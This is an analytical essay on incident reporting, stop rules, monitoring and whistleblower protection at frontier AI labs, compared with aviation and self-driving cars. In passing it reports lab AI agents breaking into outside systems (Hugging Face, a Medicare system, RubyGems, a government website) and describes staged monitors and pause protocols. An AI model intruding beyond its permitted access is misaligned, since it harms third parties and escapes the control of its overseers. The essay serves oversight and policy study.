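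Labs might then send regulators hundreds of trivial reports. An AI regulator could set a short deadline for severe incidents and a monthly one for the rest, as NHTSA does for crashes. It could also require the lab to contact the victim directly within a few days in every case.

In the United States, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley have proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of advanced AI systems to give information to the Department of Energy before deploying them. The department would also collect data on the likelihood of harmful incidents, including loss of control. The bill would address dangers before anyone dies, but an incident during internal testing can happen months before deployment. OpenAI has said it is "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.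 A common standard would make it harder for a lab to dismiss an awkward incident as only research after the fact.

A reporting deadline would not make a lab look for incidents, so lawmakers could also require labs to keep records of what their agents do online and to search those records regularly. OpenAI and Anthropic both reviewed vast numbers of old runs within weeks of deciding to, so companies of their size can do this work.

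The people who see an incident first also need protection. SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. At Cruise, the first people to see evidence of the dragging were contractors. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would protect a wider group.

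Aviation goes further by rewarding people who report their own mistakes. American pilots can send confidential reports to NASA, and those who report an unintentional violation within ten days generally avoid a penalty, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes lower penalties for self-reporting, which would apply the same idea to labs.

Australia's inquiry into whether OpenAI committed a crime will matter to other labs deciding whether and when to report breaches. If prosecutors charge OpenAI over a breach that Australia learned about only from the company's own email, lawyers may advise other labs not to disclose theirs. But if the government overlooks the 29-day delay in reporting, labs will have less reason to report quickly. The government could avoid both problems by treating the breach leniently and penalising the delay.

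## What a lab can do inside so that the fear helps

Uber's managers had every reason to avoid a fatal crash, but the unit had no routine that led them to use a second operator or halt a test. A lab could have the same problem if its executives dread a catastrophe while its engineers leave a test connected to the internet. Better routines can connect executives' fears to engineers' daily work, and a lab can adopt most of them without a new law.

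### Budgeting for the harm

To avoid spending too little on preventing harm it could never pay for, a lab can first estimate that harm and then set its safety budget as if it would have to pay for all of it. In the basic model, this would add about $115 million to the safety budget of the $10 billion company that could do $100 billion of harm. The extra spending would reduce the company's expected loss by only $45 million, leaving its owners about $70 million worse off, but total expected harm would fall by $450 million.

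Anthropic took a step in this direction with its *Risk Report* (February 2026), which assessed dangers to society instead of to the company. For each danger, the report considered how much risk Anthropic's models add to the risk from other developers, and how large the risk would be if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. Without the second question, any lab could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's.

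Anthropic rated all four dangers it examined as low or very low, and concluded that its work passed "a societal cost-benefit test". But it was judging itself, and ratings in words are hard to turn into a budget. "Very low" could describe a chance of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. If a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm is $1 billion in the first case and $10 million in the second.

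OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts an incident as severe if it could kill more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion. It rules out deployment while the remaining risk is too high, but it does not tie spending to those figures.

Labs can also break promises about safety budgets. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to a team studying how to control very capable AI. It dissolved the team a year later, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that much. A lab could make such a promise harder to break by publishing what it spends on safety and requiring the board to approve any cut.

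### Finding near misses

A shared log of near misses could have helped OpenAI connect the warnings it had before the Hugging Face breach, if someone had been required to read every entry and look for similar ones. Each entry should explain how close the event came to doing harm and what stopped it.

Since September, OpenAI has let any employee flag suspected model misbehaviour for its safety and alignment teams to review, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI's governance framework provides for a review of lessons after an incident, but only "if needed". Managers are most likely to skip this review when nobody got hurt.

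A lab also has to search old records for incidents it missed, and the time this takes depends heavily on the number of false alarms. Suppose a lab searches 481 million records, as Anthropic did, and someone spends half an hour checking each alarm. If the software wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, checking the false alarms takes about 2,400 hours, a little more than a year's work for one person. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, checking them takes one person about 120 years.

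OpenAI tries to limit this cost by checking in stages. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes cheap detectors that examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. By August OpenAI required this monitoring whenever its more capable models used tools during tests or reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. Monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the cost of the computing it covered.

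### Deciding in advance what stops a test

Cruise's leaders were dealing with regulators and reporters on the same afternoon that they had to decide whether to ground their fleet. A company can make that decision more calmly beforehand by listing the events that require it to stop work and naming someone on duty who can order a halt. Someone who isn't responsible for a launch should then decide when to restart.

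OpenAI has a rule of this kind for its training and tests. Its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company said in November that it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

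These rules might have prevented the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents got in. OpenAI aims to issue alerts within 30 minutes, so with another 30 minutes to investigate, staff could have stopped the test about an hour after the first sign of trouble. But this depends on staff following the rule even when they are tired late at night, and the rule is worded with "expects" rather than the stronger "requires".

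False alarms are the main drawback. Suppose a pause costs $1 million and a breach would do $50 million of harm. Pausing is worthwhile if an alarm has more than a 2 per cent chance of being real, so a good rule could produce almost 49 false alarms out of every 50. Staff will soon resent such a rule unless managers explain this and don't penalise them for the lost time.

Labs also decide whether to hold a model back by testing its abilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous ability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development too. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the first Critical rating, for Astra's ability to find and exploit unknown security flaws. Google has similar thresholds, and in September it added levels below them to track dangers earlier, according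 to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026). A week later, it withheld its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

A threshold restrains a lab only if someone can enforce it. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. A board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. OpenAI can also change the rules, and it was rewriting them in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July, but OpenAI said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

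A better rule would require people to justify continuing rather than stopping. Robbie Miller had to argue for grounding Uber's cars, and its executives did nothing. In September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that labs should have to document why training is safe before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. An engineer with doubts could then decline to sign. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new generation of models behaves in ways that are hard to predict.

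### Starting the clock at detection

A fixed deadline for a short first notice would have prevented most of OpenAI's 29-day delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach. According to CPO Magazine, Illinois legislators have passed a bill that would require developers to report critical safety failures within 72 hours. European privacy law also gives companies 72 hours to report many leaks of personal data.

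The next table applies a 72-hour limit to the Medicare breach and compares it with faster detection. The last column is based on a purely illustrative 1 per cent chance each day that another intruder would find the same weakness before Australia heard about it.

| Timeline | Days to detect | Days to report | Total | Chance of another intruder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 54 | 29 | 83 | 57% |
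| 72-hour notice | 54 | 3 | 57 | 44% |
| Detection in 8 days, as with Hugging Face | 8 | 29 | 37 | 31% |
| Both | 8 | 3 | 11 | 10% |

The 72-hour rule removes most of the delay after detection but does not speed up detection itself. A lab that could fund only one of these improvements should therefore choose better monitoring, but a notice rule costs so little that any lab should be able to do both.

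Under the notice rule, OpenAI's deadline would have been Saturday, 15 August, so a telephone call would have been safer than an email alone. The first notice need only include what the model reached and when, whether it still has access, and who to call. It should leave out the cause, because early explanations are often wrong, as Anthropic's was in July. A full account can follow within a few weeks.

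A lab could still evade the deadline by taking a long time to confirm an incident. The clock should therefore start when an employee, contractor or automated alarm first provides credible evidence of one. At Cruise, that would have been the night of the crash.

OpenAI's new disclosure process has deadlines, but they are weakest for incidents in which a victim may still need to be warned. The company promises to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12. If those periods had started on 12 August, they would have ended on 20 and 28 August. But Fried and Sabin reported that complex cases involving third parties will generally take longer, and the Medicare breach would probably have been one of them. OpenAI may issue an early notice in such cases. A firm deadline for privately warning the victim would do more good than a deadline for telling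 the public.

### Keeping investigators apart from the defence

At Cruise, the people working out what had happened were also defending the company. A lab can separate these jobs by having an investigator report directly to a board committee. Lawyers and communications staff could comment on the investigator's account but not edit it, except to remove material the law requires the lab to keep private. A candid account would probably cost the lab more in some lawsuits, because it would help the people suing. American law reduces this problem after transport accidents by keeping the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages, but a lab's own investigation has no such protection.

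OpenAI's handling of the German wiki shows why separation might help. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with Hugging Face. A spokesperson said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation. Even if that is true, an independent investigator would have had less reason to wait than executives who were already dealing with another scandal.

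Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, reported that 90 Google specialists who assess Gemini's risks would move from DeepMind, starting in September, to the division that handles public policy and government relations. The move may free them from managers who want to launch a model. But they will work for managers who want governments to think well of Google, which will make it harder to write a report that embarrasses the company.

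Outside investigators can help if they can see enough. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess the company's models and safeguards from inside. The rules for these assessments cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Two months earlier, Transluce had reported OpenAI's agents for trying to hack a government website, so OpenAI did not choose only friendly assessors. Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). These groups may still become reluctant to criticise a company that can end their access.

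### What aviation does for people who report mistakes

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The FAA started a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. So NASA, which has no power to punish them, has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send it reports. NASA's analysts may call the person who sent a report for more details. They then remove anything that could identify that person and send back the part of the form with their name on it. They publish reports in a database and alert the FAA and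 airlines to urgent hazards. People have sent in more than two million reports.

A report can also protect the person who sends it from punishment. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they meet all these conditions:

- they did not break the rule deliberately
- the event involved no crime or accident and did not show that they were unqualified
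- the FAA has not found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years
- they sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA can also punish someone for a violation it learned about another way, but it can't use the person's report as evidence. The protection therefore mainly covers honest mistakes and near misses that the authorities would otherwise rarely hear about.

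AI labs could pay for a similar system run by a neutral organisation. An engineer who accidentally left a test connected to the internet could report it without fear of a regulator's penalty, while someone who deliberately switched off monitoring would get no protection. Reports of incidents that seriously harmed someone would go to the authorities. The system would cost little compared with training a model, but some careless people would escape punishment. Nobody could use the reports to work out how common incidents are, because people choose whether to report, and incidents that nobody noticed would go unreported.

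### Protection for people who raise the alarm

An employee who thinks the company is ignoring a danger needs the employer's protection more than a regulator's. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) provides an anonymous reporting line, forbids retaliation and lets people report to outside authorities without telling the company first. It also covers contractors, though OpenAI asks them to take some concerns to their own employer first.

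OpenAI's policy treats safety concerns less formally than misconduct. The company aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and give an update within 30. For some types of misconduct, it may check for retaliation a month or so after closing the case. AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, welcomed these commitments and the separate category for safety concerns, but the deadlines appear only in the misconduct procedure. For a safety concern, the compliance team consults experts and decides whether to take it to senior leaders or the board, and the policy states that this is not a formal investigation.

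OpenAI can reasonably defend the difference, because many safety concerns are disagreements about research that an investigator can't settle. But Miller's email to Uber's executives was also a disagreement about how much risk to accept. A deadline for answering him and an automatic copy to the board would have helped more than a friendly discussion.

The policy may not protect someone who warns a victim. The outside authorities it lists are regulators, police and legislators, and it treats unauthorised disclosure to other third parties as misconduct. So an employee who told RubyGems whose agents had attacked it might have broken OpenAI's rules.

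Other labs have similar policies. In the 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic let staff report breaches anonymously and promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. Google's general code of conduct forbids retaliation. But a company can weaken its own policy, so legal protection matters more when a report might threaten the company's survival.

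The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 mainly cover employees who work on the most serious risks. European rules cover a much wider group, including contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former employees. But they protect people who go to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the public is in imminent danger.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

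On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the company would use the time to improve its security and the model's alignment. Ortutay reported that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security, after moving dozens in previous months. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its software for detecting misuse. It will not use a frontier model for research into making AI more capable during the first 14 days after training.

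The delay could cost far more than moving the staff. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in almost $8 billion in revenue every six weeks. If the next model would raise revenue by 5 per cent, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $390 million. Moving 100 engineers for the same six weeks would cost about $12 million if each costs $1 million a year. The 5 per cent and the $1 million are guesses.

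Amodei said no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. If so, Anthropic, unlike Uber, acted before an accident forced it to. OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning in August, but only after the Hugging Face breach and early signs that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. But Anthropic had spent part of the summer tracing break-ins by its own models, and those break-ins may well have influenced its standards even if no single incident caused the delay.

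Some people doubt that the delay will achieve much. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the lost time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that postponing pretraining would make dangerous capabilities arrive only two or three days later, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low. He expected the 14-day wait to do more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps it up while AI increasingly speeds up that research. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland thought would delay full automation by about two months.

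A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could settle this by checking what the computers were doing before and during the pause.

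Lifland's estimate measures only how much later the danger arrives, but a delay can also help if it leaves the company better prepared. A hundred people can do about as much work in six weeks as one person can in 12 years. The delay is probably a real investment in safety and a much smaller slowdown than "six weeks" suggests.

### How far a lab can go alone

Labs have adopted these practices unevenly, so a careful lab may take on burdens that its rivals avoid. Google's entries in the table draw partly on its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers monitoring and independent testing.

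| Practice | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget based on harm | Assesses harm to society, but has no published budget rule | Defines severe harm, but has no published budget rule | Has danger thresholds, but no published budget rule |
| Finding missed incidents | Searched 481 million records | Searched billions of runs and expanded monitoring | Monitors its models |
| Rules for stopping | 14-day wait before using new models in capabilities research | Pause if staff can't dismiss a critical alert in 30 minutes | Extra safeguards at set danger levels |
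| Reporting deadlines | EU code | EU code, plus its own for simpler cases | EU code |
| Independent checks | Embedded evaluators | Embedded assessors | Outside testers |
| Protected reporting | Anonymous channel for policy breaches | Anonymous line for all concerns | General ban on retaliation |

Most of these practices would barely slow a lab down. Telephoning a victim or running an anonymous reporting line gives competitors no advantage, so competition is a poor excuse for doing neither. Postponing a model, however, can put a lab behind, since American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei. A lab with a 13-week lead could delay twice by six weeks and stay a week ahead, but a third such delay would put it five weeks behind.

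OpenAI's rules allow for this pressure. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the danger had changed, and to announce the adjustment publicly. This is more honest than quietly ignoring the rules, but it lets the least careful lab weaken the safeguards at others.

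Amodei argues competition can also improve safety. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but worried that candidates might name a practice just to seem a good fit. He also thought even Anthropic's standards were far too low, so copying them would not be enough. Recruitment probably helps most with practices that staff can see and that require little sacrifice, and is less likely to persuade a competitor to give up its lead.

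Both companies now want governments to deal with the expensive part. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for joint action by labs and for government measures that change their incentives. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that a government should be able to block unsafe models much as the FAA can ground aircraft. His November essay added that new rules should not weaken companies' liability for harm, and Mowshowitz agreed that liability was vital but not enough on its own. A rule that made every lab wait would let a worried executive postpone a model without losing customers to a less worried competitor.
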